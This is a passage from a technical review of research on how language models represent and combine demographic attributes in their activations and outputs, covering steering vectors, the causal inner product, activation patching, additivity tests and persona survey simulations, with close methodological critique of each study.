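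If unbalanced texts caused the overlap, subtracting it corrects an error. But if the model itself associates women with youth, subtraction produces a gender vector that is more separate from age than anything the model uses when it processes "female". Steering with that vector tests what gender would do without the association, which may be useful to know, but it doesn't test what the model's own representation of gender does.

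### What a cosine can show

All of this assumes that angles between activation vectors are meaningful, and interpreting a cosine requires a baseline. According to *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critical analysis of work by Park and others, the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore a slight overlap, but far more than would be expected between random vectors.

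Unlike random vectors, activations share a large common component, whatever the text. In Mistral-7B, Robbani found that the average of the activations for many demographic groups was 95% as long as a typical group's activation, which implies an average cosine of about 0.9 between groups. Subtracting one group's average from another's cancels the common component, so researchers should compare these differences rather than the activations themselves.

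A more basic problem is that the angles between directions can change without changing the model's behaviour, because its token scores depend only on dot products between the final activation and the tokens' output vectors. Multiplying the first number in every output vector by 3 and dividing the first number in every final activation by 3 leaves every dot product, and therefore every probability, unchanged. But two directions among the output vectors that were at right angles, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8.

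Park and colleagues show that this is true of any invertible linear transformation of the output vectors, as long as the activations are transformed to compensate. Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it gives no obvious reason to prefer one version's angles over another's. Ma cites a related result by Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus on how training can stretch the axes of an embedding space. Ma therefore uses cosine only as an indication of direction and also reports the dot product, which reflects length as well.

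### An inner product built on separable concepts

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is one of many. Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product under which causally separable concepts have perpendicular directions. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. By this definition, race and party are causally separable however strongly they are correlated in the population.

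In practice, researchers estimate this "causal inner product" from the output vectors of the whole vocabulary:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much they vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. Multiplying by its inverse undoes any stretching. If the output vectors in the earlier example have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 9/9 − 1 = 0, so the two directions are perpendicular again. The estimate assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of causally separable concepts are independent. The word is drawn from the vocabulary rather than from ordinary text because in ordinary text the concepts may well be correlated.

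The proposal is attractive because it would link the geometry of the directions to the effects of steering. Park and colleagues prove that if a concept has a direction in their sense, adding it to the final activation changes the probability of that concept without changing the probabilities of causally separable ones. They tested the theory on Meta's LLaMA-2. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the directions for male to female, English to French and country to capital were mutually orthogonal where the concepts were causally separable.

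This theory only partly fits demographic personas. It defines a concept by pairs of single words that differ only in that concept. Gender has many such pairs, but there are no obvious ones for being 60 rather than 20. The theory also describes the model's last step, while much of the evidence on demographic directions comes from the middle layers.

The more serious objection is that the causal inner product makes almost everything perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* took the code from a follow-up to Park and colleagues' work and ran it on new sets of words. Joy came out nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made up of random objects also came out nearly perpendicular, as did concepts in a model whose output vectors were random numbers. This happens because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ pushes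 all the output vectors towards right angles with each other. With at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make them exactly perpendicular. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but they have thousands of dimensions, which is enough to make the vectors nearly perpendicular.

A value near zero is therefore poor evidence that a model represents two attributes separately. Values well away from zero are more informative. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies the method to languages, interprets entries near zero as approximate separability and structured deviations from zero as leftover association between concepts. Given the critique, only the interpretation of structured deviations seems reliable.

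### Attributes with more than two values

Gender has two values in these experiments, so one vector can connect their average activations. Race has at least three values in most datasets. The differences between the average activations for k values span at most k − 1 dimensions. For White, Black and Asian personas, these differences lie in a plane, because the vector from White to Asian is the sum of the vectors from White to Black and from Black to Asian. To test whether gender is separable from race, a researcher has to compare the gender vector with the whole plane, because the vector could be perpendicular to the White–Black difference but not to the White–Asian one.

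Park and others extended their theory to such attributes in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts*. They proposed that the values of a category form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. They reported such shapes for kinds of animal in Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. The same critique found simplices for random categories too, which is not surprising because any three points not on one line form a triangle. A triangle of White, Black and Asian activations would show only that no group lies exactly between the other two.

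In real models, even a plane may be too simple to represent race. *Tracing the Latent Threads* found information about race and ethnicity spread over many internal features, including ones for geography, language, culture and history, and the emphasis differed between models. A Black–White vector then combines these features. It could overlap with a religion vector through geography and with an age vector through history, and orthogonalising it against one of those vectors would not remove its overlap with the other.

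The geometry of race can also depend on the prompt. Robbani described the same groups to Mistral-7B in four templates. For groups defined by race and religion, the correlation between distances in the residual stream and distances in survey data was 0.07 with one template and 0.27 after averaging over all four. At the best attention heads, the corrected estimates were 0.21–0.32, compared with 0.59–0.63 for groups defined by age and party. These correlations measure how well the model's arrangement of groups matches the survey data, not whether the attributes are separable. But if the arrangement shifts with the template, an angle between race and religion measured with one template may not hold for others.

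Ordered attributes have an advantage here partly because of the wording of their labels. For education and income, the similarity of the labels, as measured by a small separate language model, correlated with the survey distances at about 0.64. After controlling for the labels, the correlation at the head Robbani studied most closely was 0.35 for education and income and 0.59 for age and party.

If a model represents age along a curve, the angle between its age vector and another attribute's vector also depends on which ages the researcher compares. Suppose the average activations for personas aged 20, 40 and 60 are (0, 0), (2, 1) and (4, 0). Steering a 20-year-old persona halfway toward the average for 60-year-olds leads to (2, 0), but the average for 40-year-olds is (2, 1). The vectors from 20 to 40 and from 40 to 60 have a cosine of 0.6, so a gender vector could be perpendicular to one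 and not to the other. Comparing the vectors for successive decades would be a simple test for curvature.

The days of the week, for which Ma cites Engels and colleagues (2024), are the extreme case. They lie on a circle, where a single direction gives the same reading for pairs of days on opposite sides, so identifying the day takes two directions. There is no reason to expect age to be circular, but researchers who estimate an age direction from two endpoints assume that age follows a straight line, when they ought to test this.

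### Steering gender in a dictator game

Ma's experiment is the most direct attempt to show that a steering vector for one demographic variable does not affect others. It used Llama 3.1-8B in a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to transfer to another. Ma gave the model a random gender and an age between 20 and 60. The other player was a stranger whom the model's persona would or would not meet afterwards. In the "give" version, the model could transfer between $0 and $20, and in the "take" version it could also take up to $20 from the other player.

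Ma ran 1,000 baseline trials without steering. In 571 of them the model calculated both players' final amounts correctly, and Ma used only these. The model gave nothing in 200 and half in 371. A logistic regression then estimated how each variable changed the odds of giving anything:

| Variable | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give" version | 1.059 | 2.88 | below 0.001 |
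| Players will meet | 0.815 | 2.26 | below 0.001 |
| Female persona | 0.211 | 1.24 | 0.256 |
| Age, per year | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.901 |

Ma then calculated a vector for each variable from the differences between average activations, and orthogonalised it against the others. Another vector, v_D, ran from trials where the model gave nothing to trials where it gave $10. Before orthogonalisation, the gender vector had a cosine of between 0.25 and 0.75 with v_D, depending on the layer. After orthogonalisation, its dot product with v_D was tiny, so the original cosine overstated gender's influence.

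Ma steered the model by injecting the projection of the corrected gender vector onto v_D, rather than the corrected vector itself, at 31 layers and 61 strengths from strongly negative to strongly positive. For each of the 1,891 combinations of layer and strength, Ma ran 1,000 new trials and a separate regression. The coefficient for "female" was significant in 320 combinations (17%), and in 284 of those, no other variable was significantly affected. When another variable did change, it was usually whether the players would meet. Ma concludes that the vectors are largely independent.

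The other results make this hard to accept. If steering controlled the effect of gender, pushing away from "female" should have lowered the coefficient, but 315 of the 320 significant coefficients were positive, including some at negative steering strengths. The absolute correlation between strength and coefficient was below 0.05. Ma acknowledges finding no clear pattern and suggests complex interactions inside the model as an explanation.

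Chance offers a simpler explanation. Ma's 320 significant results are roughly what would occur if steering had no effect on the coefficient, so the 284 cases in which nothing else changed are no evidence of independence. The unsteered model already had a coefficient of 0.211, with a standard error of about 0.19. If 0.211 is the true difference between female and male personas, repeating the baseline 1,891 times would give a significant result about 20% of the time, or about 390 times, nearly always positive. A true difference of zero would not fit the data, because only 5% of the tests, or about 95, would reach significance, and about half of those would be negative, whereas only five of Ma's were.

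There is also a problem with the injected vector. Its formula is

p = (v_(G|others) · v_D / ‖v_D‖²) v_D

The fraction is a single number, so p is a longer, shorter or reversed copy of v_D. The same calculation for age or for the version of the game would give a vector along the same line, so the injected vectors of different variables are parallel after projection, although Ma describes them as orthogonal. Ma chose the projection to avoid side effects on the style of the answers, but it also removed the difference in direction between the vectors for gender and age.

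Adding p to every trial, as the formula implies, would push female and male personas equally towards giving, so it should mainly change how often the model gives overall, not the gap between genders. Consistent with this, steering on average raised the number of usable trials from 571 to 615 and lowered the regression's pseudo-R², a measure of how well the variables predict the decision, from 0.077 to 0.050. Ma attributes both changes to an extra push towards making a decision, which the listed variables do not capture. A fairer test of separability would inject the whole corrected gender vector and check whether the model treats the persona as more female but no younger.

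### Overlap between bias vectors

An older experiment found substantial overlap, though between vectors of a different kind. In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Lu and Rimsky (2024) built vectors for gender, race and religion from pairs of answers, one stereotyped and one anti-stereotyped. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the cosine similarity between the gender and race vectors was about 0.8 and stayed fairly stable across layers. In the base model, which was not trained on human feedback, the similarity was lower and tended to fall in later layers. Comparing the religion vector with the gender and race vectors showed the same pattern.

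The overlap also appeared in the model's outputs. Steering towards bias alone made the chat model refuse to answer, so Lu and Rimsky also subtracted a refusal vector. With the race vector, the model then gave a woman's job as "teacher" and a man's as "software engineer", and it described a Muslim man as a terrorist. With the gender vector, it made both the woman and the man doctors. In these completions, the race vector produced more gender stereotyping than the gender vector, which Lu and Rimsky attribute to the larger number of examples used to create it. The comparison is only suggestive because they give single completions, not rates.

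These vectors run from unbiased to biased answers, not from male to female or from white to Black. A model could represent gender and race at right angles and still have one common direction for offensive stereotypes. Every bias vector pointed partly away from the refusal vector, which supports this reading. Lu and Rimsky think that training on human feedback taught the model to group different biases together as topics to refuse. The 0.8 is therefore weak evidence about whether a gender direction and a race direction overlap, but it suggests that building those directions from stereotyped sentences could also pick up the common stereotype direction.

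### Which personas share activations

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for overlap without computing directions. They used statements that a language model had written for 14 personas: four political ones, five ethical theories and five personality traits, none defined by race, gender or age. In three models with 32 layers each, activations for statements that matched a persona differed most from activations for those that did not in the final third of the layers. Probes for stated demographics, by contrast, often do well by the middle layers. The two findings are compatible because a probe needs only one direction that separates the groups, whereas Cintas and colleagues measured how far apart the groups were along the main axes of variation.

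Cintas and colleagues then used a search procedure to find which of the 4,096 numbers in the last layer of Llama 3 8B took unusual values for each persona. The ethical theories had the most in common, with 17.55% of the numbers unusual for all five, compared with 9.42% for the four political personas and 7.62% for the five personality traits. Between 2.05% and 5.54% of the numbers were specific to each political persona, compared with at most 1.39% for each ethical theory. They conclude that the model represents political views in more distinct places, and that ethical views may be harder to control one at a time.

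However, two vectors can use the same coordinates and still point in different directions. For example, (1, 1) is perpendicular to (1, −1) and opposite to (−1, −1), though all three use both coordinates. Among the political personas, the largest intersection was between conservative and liberal, the pair one would least expect to be similar. A single political direction with the two personas at opposite ends would produce this result.

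## What happens inside when two demographic cues appear together

Even if race and gender had perfectly separate directions, the activation for a text that hints at both might not be the sum of the two, because the model's layers are nonlinear. Yan and colleagues tested this in five models by giving each model the cues separately and then together, and comparing the resulting activations. Their experiment is the most direct test yet of whether v_AB equals v_A + v_B for demographic attributes.

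### Four versions of a conversation

GPT-4o wrote conversations between a user and an assistant for 50 scenarios. The user never states a demographic attribute but gives cues, such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration, using the slang phrase "no cap" or asking about playground games. The neutral version replaces these cues with sentences without demographic associations and keeps the assistant's turns on the same topics. Every conversation ends with a request for five films, listed only by title and year.

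For single attributes, all five user turns contain a cue. There are nine conditions: three for race (Black, Asian and White), two for gender, and four for age (child, adolescent, adult and older adult). For pairs of attributes, the conversation has four user turns, two for each attribute. Comparing it with a conversation that has four race cues would mix up the effect of combining attributes with the effect of having fewer cues for each. Yan and colleagues therefore built "dose-matched" versions, which keep one attribute's two cues and replace the other's with neutral sentences:

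| Version | Two of the user's turns | The other two turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Race cues | Gender cues |
| Race only | The same race cues | Neutral sentences |
| Gender only | Neutral sentences | The same gender cues |
| Neutral | Neutral sentences | Neutral sentences |

They did the same for race with age and for gender with age, and varied the order of the cues. The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model always generated its most probable next token, so the same conversation produced the same films every time.

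The researchers use two measures to compare the recommended films with those the model recommends after the neutral conversation. For the plot distance, they look up each film's plot summary, use a separate small language model to turn each list's five summaries into one vector, and subtract the cosine between the cued and neutral vectors from 1. This measures how much the list changed, but not how. For the tag rate, GPT-4o labels each film as neutral or associated with a group (for example, *Moonlight* as Black and *Parasite* as Asian). The tag rate is the share of the five films with the relevant label, minus the share in the neutral list. One of the researchers relabelled 90 films without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 93% of those for race and 83% for gender, but only 63% for age.

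Black cues and child cues shifted the recommendations of all five models. White cues shifted those of none.

### Which layers to look at

The activation contrast is the activation at the last token of the request in the cued conversation, minus the activation at the same place in the neutral one. Yan and colleagues chose the layers by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on the cued conversation and saved its activation at one layer. They then ran it on the neutral conversation, replaced the activation at that layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. If the model's next-token probabilities now resembled those for the cued conversation, the layer scored highly:

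score = 1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The published formula also adds a small constant to the denominator. A score of 1 means the patch reproduces the cue's whole effect, and 0 means it reproduces none. The researchers excluded the 40% of conversations in which the cue changed the probabilities least. They kept the ten best layers for each condition, then pooled the two attributes' lists for each pair of attributes, which gave 12 to 26 layers.

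This score favours late layers by construction. After the attention part of the last layer, the final position receives nothing more from the rest of the conversation, so a patch there reproduces the cued output exactly and scores 1, whatever the cue. The chosen layers are therefore probably late ones, where the activation nearly determines the first word of the first film title. When Yan and colleagues inspected conversations with large effects, 20 tokens accounted for more than 90% of the divergence, and these were the openings of titles associated with the group. A contrast at such a layer may represent the choice of film more than anything about the user.

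### The size of the contrast and the size of the shift

Before combining cues, the researchers checked whether the contrast is related to behaviour. For each of the 50 scenarios, they divided the contrast's length by the length of the activation for the request alone and averaged this ratio over the chosen layers. They then correlated the average with the change in the films across scenarios. The highest correlation was 0.87, for Asian cues and plot distance in Llama. For Black cues, the correlations across the five models ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 with plot distance and from 0.72 to 0.85 with the tag rate. For child cues, the correlations were lower but positive in every model.

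For White cues, the correlation between tag rate and plot distance was at most 0.34, and in four models the tag rate varied too little to calculate one. Yan and colleagues take this as support for the link, because the correlation weakens where behaviour does not change. However, any correlation weakens when one quantity barely varies, so the White condition adds little evidence. It also doesn't show whether the models fail to register White cues or already recommend by default what they would recommend to a White user. Adult cues are harder to reconcile with the proposed link, because they significantly shifted the recommendations of Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, yet the correlations in those two models were between −0.02 and 0.06.

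The strong correlations are less surprising if the layers are late, since a large change just before the output should go with a large change in the output. The researchers do not attribute the correlations specifically to demographic content. A cue sentence also has a topic, so a user who mentions anime may get anime recommendations without the model inferring anything about race.

### Fitting the mixed contrast

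For every scenario and layer, Yan and colleagues calculated v_A and v_B from the two dose-matched conversations and v_AB from the mixed one. They then fitted the weights α and β by least squares and measured the quality of the fit by how short the remainder is:

fit = 1 − ‖v_AB − (αv_A + βv_B)‖ / ‖v_AB‖

The fit ranges from 0, when the two vectors reproduce none of the mixed one, to 1, when they reproduce it exactly. It is based on lengths, so it looks worse than more familiar measures based on squared lengths would. The remainder is perpendicular to the fitted part, so by Pythagoras the fit accounts for 1 − (1 − fit)² of the squared length. The table gives the average fits over all five models and three pairs of attributes, with approximate shares of the squared length calculated from those averages.

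| Vectors used to reproduce the mixed contrast | Mean fit | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Both single-cue vectors from the same scenario | 0.646 | 87% |
| The better of those two vectors alone | 0.443 | 69% |
| Both single-cue vectors from another scenario | 0.095 | 18% |

In Llama, the average weights over 278 usable conversations were 0.84 for race and 0.80 for gender. These are closer to exact addition, where both weights would be 1, than to averaging or dominance. They also rule out an even mixture in which race dominates half the conversations and gender the other half, since both average weights would then be ½.

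The least-squares weights were below 1 on average in all 15 combinations of model and pair. This could mean that each cue contributes slightly less when the other is present. It could also be an effect of noise, because least squares shrinks weights when the vectors it uses contain random variation, and these vectors come from single conversations. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

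### How much of the fit is about demographics

Using both vectors improved on the better single vector in all 6,185 cases. A least-squares fit with two vectors can never be worse than a fit with one, because it can set one weight to zero, so only the size of the gain is informative. Yan and colleagues found average gains of 0.19 to 0.23, depending on the model and pair, whereas a random second vector in a space of thousands of dimensions would add almost nothing.

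However, the second vector isn't random, because the notation implies that all three contrasts subtract the activation for the same neutral conversation. Anything peculiar to that conversation therefore appears in all of them. Suppose the cues do nothing and each of the four versions only adds a random shift to the activation, with the four shifts equal in length and perpendicular to one another. The three contrasts still share the neutral conversation's shift, so least squares gives each vector a weight of ⅓ and the two together a fit of 0.18, compared with 0.13 for one vector. A shared neutral conversation could therefore produce some fit, but not a fit of 0.65 or a gain of 0.20.

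Reusing the cue sentences is a more serious problem. As the table of versions shows, the race-only conversation contains exactly the race cues of the mixed one, and the gender-only conversation exactly its gender cues. Imagine that the activation at the last token were just a sum of contributions from the user's sentences. Write R and G for the contributions of the race and gender cues, and F₁ and F₂ for those of the neutral sentences they replace. The contrasts would be

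v_A = R − F₁, v_B = G − F₂ and v_AB = R + G − F₁ − F₂

so v_AB would equal v_A + v_B exactly. This would be just as true if R came from sentences about gardening and G from sentences about chess. A good fit is therefore evidence that the effects of separate sentences roughly add up at the last token, which is weaker than showing that the model adds two representations of demographic attributes.

The result still shows that information associated with both sets of cues reaches the position where the model begins its answer. If the model had discarded the gender cues when race cues were present, the mixed contrast would not contain G, and the weight for gender would have been near zero.

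If race cues always pushed the activation in the same direction, vectors from one scenario should work in another with the same combination of groups. The drop from 0.646 to 0.095 when the vectors come from another scenario means that most of the information that adds together is specific to the conversation. Yan and colleagues similarly describe the linear structure as highly specific to each sample.

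The drop somewhat exaggerates how much the vectors differ between scenarios, because any match depends on the common part of both sets of vectors. Suppose that everything adds exactly, that the race and gender vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and that a share s of each vector's squared length is common to all scenarios. Vectors from another scenario would then account for only s² of the mixed vector's squared length. Since 18% is about 0.42², roughly two-fifths of each vector's squared length could be common. That part would include anything that distinguishes cued conversations from neutral ones, such as the mention of a particular food or festival, so two-fifths is an upper limit on the share that comes from a general demographic direction.

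It would also help to put two pairs of sentences without demographic associations through the same design and see whether they fit as well. Another useful comparison would keep the scenario fixed but build the race vector from race cues that don't appear in the mixed conversation. If the fit held up in the second comparison, it could not come from repeating the same sentences.

### Why the films seem to add less

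In the outputs of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the plot distance for the mixed conversation was 28–38% less than the sum of the distances for the two single-cue conversations. Between 68% and 85% of conversations fell below the additive prediction. They conclude that the outputs are strictly sub-additive, although the activations largely add.

The prediction is flawed because it counts noise twice. Almost any change in a conversation's wording may lead the model to a different film, so two lists of films can differ for reasons unrelated to demographics. A plot distance therefore has a noise floor, a value above zero that it would have even if the cues carried no demographic information. The prediction adds the race and gender distances, each of which includes this floor, while the mixed distance includes it only once.

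Suppose, using invented numbers, that any rewording produces a distance of 0.10 and each attribute adds 0.05. Each single-cue distance is then 0.15, and adding the two gives a predicted mixed distance of 0.30. The actual mixed distance is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20, which is 33% lower than predicted, even though the effects of the attributes add perfectly. If neither attribute had any effect, the mixed distance would be 50% lower than predicted.

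The double-counted floor explains the whole shortfall if it makes up between 56% and 76% of the average single-cue distance. This is plausible, because 10 of the 27 single-attribute conditions for these three models showed no significant shift on either measure, even though those conversations had five cues instead of two. Yan and colleagues compared single-cue distances with a baseline from neutral conversations to test whether cues had any effect, but did not subtract a baseline from the additive prediction. The 28–38% figure is therefore an upper estimate of how much the outputs depart from addition, and the true departure could be small.

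Their own results for tags point the same way. For these they calculated

mixed − A only − B only + neutral

which adds the neutral value back and so avoids counting it twice. For the tag rate of the first attribute in each pair, none of 90 comparisons was significant after correction, and the average was −0.0007, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. For the second attribute, 3 of 90 were significant, all for age in Mistral. The researchers cite this test to rule out super-additive effects, in which two cues together do more than the sum. But an average so close to zero is no sign of sub-additivity either. Tagged films are rare in many conditions, so the test could miss modest effects, and positive and negative ones could cancel.

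Films tagged with both attributes were somewhat rarer than they would be if the two tags occurred independently. They were rarer in 86 of 130 cases.

Neither output measure is directly comparable with the fit inside the model. The fit compares vectors, which have directions, while the plot distance is a single number. In their survey experiments, Rennard and Xypolopoulos use cosines to test how attributes combine and, separately, lengths to test how strongly the model responds.

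### When one cue changes the effect of another

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) explains that many audits of model outputs use a looser standard than interaction. In its example, being a woman raises a persona's anxiety rating by three points, and being Muslim raises its depression rating by four. A Muslim woman who gets both increases is worse off than someone with either identity alone. A common kind of audit would report this as an intersectional effect, even though the two separate effects simply add together.

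Yan and colleagues used the difference of differences to test for interactions, and found some in Llama's results for race and gender. The table gives the change in tag rates relative to neutral conversations, in percentage points:

| Cues in the conversation | Films tagged for race | Films tagged for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Asian, female | +12.0 | +14.4 |
| Asian, male | −1.2 | +11.2 |
| Black, female | +21.6 | +2.8 |
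| Black, male | +0.4 | +14.0 |
| White, female | −4.8 | +8.0 |
| White, male | −9.2 | +11.6 |

Replacing White cues with Black ones raised the share of films tagged for race by 26.4 points when the other cue was female, but by only 9.6 points when it was male. The interaction is the difference, 16.8 points, or a little under one film in a list of five. The combination of Black and female cues also produced the fewest films tagged for gender, which looks like race dominating gender. In five of the six combinations, lists with more films tagged for race tended to have fewer tagged for gender, perhaps partly because each list was limited to five films.

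Only 12 of the 405 interactions were significant after correction for multiple testing: five in Llama, six in Qwen3-14B and one in Phi-4. Mistral and Qwen3-8B had none. The researchers applied the correction separately to 45 groups of tests. If there were no real interactions, about two of those groups would be expected to contain a significant result, but seven did. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain all the significant results, though individual ones could be false positives, and no interaction remained significant when the researchers pooled the models.

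### Equal mortgage decisions, different activations

Yan and colleagues compare the gap they found between activations and outputs with one that *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports in mortgage decisions. In the mortgage experiment, a difference appears in the activations but not in the answers. The experiment varies only one attribute, so it can't show how attributes combine.

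Tripathy and Buckmann gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with White-associated names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 in favour of the White-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated name.

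The length of the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying information about race and then suppressing it. However, the typical size of the difference was about 1% of the activation in both layer 24 and layer 46, so most of the growth between those layers reflects the growth of the whole residual stream. The fall at the end may also be largely due to scale, since transformers rescale the stream before the output step.

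Steering gives better evidence that the model can use the difference. The researchers took 32 applications with White-associated names that the model had approved and added the vector pointing towards Black-associated names. Between layers 18 and 24, at a strength of 40, nearly all the approvals became denials. Subtracting the same vector for denied applications with Black-associated names changed far fewer decisions to approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, decisions on applications with Black-associated names were easier to change, and in Llama 3.1-8B steering made the output incoherent before it reliably changed any decisions. If the readout were a linear function of the activation, adding and subtracting the vector would change the gap between the approval and denial scores by equal amounts in opposite directions. The asymmetry suggests that the readout isn't linear at these strengths, although the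 asymmetry may also depend on how close each application was to the threshold. At a strength of 40, a vector 1% as long as the activation becomes a large push, 40% as long as the activation.

As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann made vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race. These had much less effect, but they were also much shorter, and the researchers multiplied them by the same strengths. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the vectors' direction and how much from their length. The same problem affects their finding that vectors from the late layers work even better at layer 24 than that layer's own vectors, because the late-layer vectors are longer.

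Changing the prompt could also produce a gap in approval rates without any steering. The researchers had another model search for instructions that lower approvals for Black-associated names. With the most effective instructions, the model approved 37.6% of new applications with White-associated names and 10.0% with Black-associated names. These instructions told the model to consider the applicant's name but did not mention race. How much an attribute in the activations affects the answer therefore depends partly on what the prompt asks the model to consider.

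*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examines questions from users who state a demographic attribute, sometimes along with an occupation. Socioeconomic status affected both the model's internal estimate of the user's expertise and its answers, while race and gender affected only the internal estimate.

### Two stated attributes

Implied attributes may combine differently from stated ones, and most research on personas uses stated ones. Robbani recorded activations for 169 groups, each defined in the prompt by two stated attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, and compared the distances between groups with survey data. In a prompt about one group, Robbani also patched in a second group's activations, replacing the output of all 32 attention heads in layer 11 of Mistral-7B at the words that state the identity. For groups defined by race and political ideology, the model's predicted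 answers moved towards the second group's real survey answers. The shift was 42% as large as the one from replacing the whole identity in the prompt. For the other five pairs of attributes, the effect at that layer did not remain statistically significant after correction.

Adding a survey question to the prompt also changed the arrangement of the groups, and in five of the six pairs it made the arrangement less similar to the survey data. For education and income, the correlation at the attention head Robbani studied most closely fell from 0.67 to 0.10. The result of testing for addition on a persona description alone may therefore not hold when the model answers a question.

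Robbani's patches replace both attributes at once, and the distances compare whole groups, so neither tests whether the attributes add. Activations of this kind could be used to test that without any neutral text. If race and party add, the vector from Democrat to Republican should be the same for Asian and Black personas. Any difference between those two vectors, beyond what a change of template produces, would mean that race and party interact inside the model.

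## How prompted personas combine attributes in their answers

Even if an activation fully represented both race and party, the model's answer could reflect only one of them. In the most extensive test of how stated attributes combine in answers, Rennard and Xypolopoulos had eight models answer survey questions on behalf of groups such as Black Republicans, then compared their answers with those of real group members. In other studies, the model judges a person described in the prompt or replies to a user with certain attributes. Attributes may combine differently in these tasks, so a result from one may not apply to another.

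### Shifts and errors

The survey data come from 15 waves of Pew's American panel, fielded between 2017 and 2021. Rennard and Xypolopoulos combined 31 values of age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education into 405 profiles with two attributes and 1,355 with three. They included a group only for questions that at least 20 of its members had answered. For each profile and question, they prompted the model to distribute 1,000 hypothetical people matching the profile among the possible answers. The models included three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and, on two waves only, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-4o-mini.

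Each result is a list of percentages, one for each possible answer, so the difference between two results is a vector. Two such differences matter here:

s_g = p_g − p_pop

e_g = p̂_g − p_g

The list p_g contains the real answers of group g, and p_pop contains those of the whole population. The group's shift is p_g − p_pop. The model's version of this shift is ŝ_g = p̂_g − p̂_pop, where p̂_g contains the model's answers for the group and p̂_pop its answers for an average American. The difference between p̂_g and p_g is the model's error for the group, which Rennard and Xypolopoulos call a bias vector.

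The size of a shift is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer to turn one set of answers into the other. On the question about paying bills, the real shift for high earners is 0.22. GPT-4o-mini shifted their answers in roughly the right direction, but by 0.55. On a question about job worries, the real shift for Hispanic respondents is 0.23, but the model gave them exactly the same answers as the average American.

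Averaged over all topics, religion (0.088) and race (0.080) shift real opinions the most, followed by party (0.071), while gender (0.039) has much less effect. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, party has the largest effect (0.130), and gender (0.074) has almost as large an effect as race (0.080). The model's answers are therefore inaccurate even when the persona has only one attribute.

### Real groups nearly add

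A model's departure from addition is an error only if attributes combine additively in real people's answers. To test this, Rennard and Xypolopoulos took the real shift s_AB for every pair of attributes on every question and calculated its cosine with three candidates: the sum s_A + s_B, s_A alone and s_B alone. They selected the candidate with the highest cosine. Cosine measures only direction, so a group whose real shift was the average of s_A and s_B would also count as additive.

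Sampling noise often makes a single attribute's shift match a pair's measured shift better than the sum does, even when the attributes add exactly. Suppose two single shifts are equally long and 40 degrees apart. Their sum lies halfway between them, 20 degrees from each. If noise turns the pair's measured shift more than 10 degrees towards one of them, that single shift becomes the closer match. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore simulated groups that add exactly and have as many respondents as the real ones. For pairs with at least 100 respondents, the sum was the best match in only 49.3% of the simulated comparisons and 44.4% of the 236,752 real ones, so the real result is close to what exact addition would produce.

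When the researchers fitted s_AB as a weighted sum of s_A and s_B, the median weights were both 0.95, close to the 1 that addition predicts. A pair's squared distance from the population was on average 0.0008 smaller than addition predicts, while the typical squared distance for a pair is 0.0147, so real groups are very slightly sub-additive. They also become more distinctive with each attribute, with the average squared distance from the population growing from 0.0082 for one attribute to 0.0204 for three.

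Addition works well, which is a little surprising because attributes are correlated. Black Americans are more likely than others to be Democrats, so the shift for Black respondents contains part of the shift for Democrats, and the sum of the two shifts counts that part twice. This may be one reason the weights are slightly below 1.

A pair's respondents also belong to both of the single groups, so all three measurements share some sampling noise, which could bias the comparison. However, among large pairs that make up only a small part of either group, the sum still won 48.7% of the contests. The finding applies to average answers to multiple-choice questions in one country. Attributes may still interact in individual lives, or in experiences that such questions do not cover.

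### The models' errors follow one attribute

The main comparison for the models uses errors instead of shifts. Rennard and Xypolopoulos use the error for a single attribute to detect whether that attribute affects the answers for a pair. If a model portrays young people as too worried and religious people as too content, and it takes account of both attributes, then its answers for young religious people should contain both errors. If they contain only one, the model has ignored the other attribute. The researchers therefore test whether e_A + e_B, e_A alone or e_B alone best explains the pair's error, e_AB.

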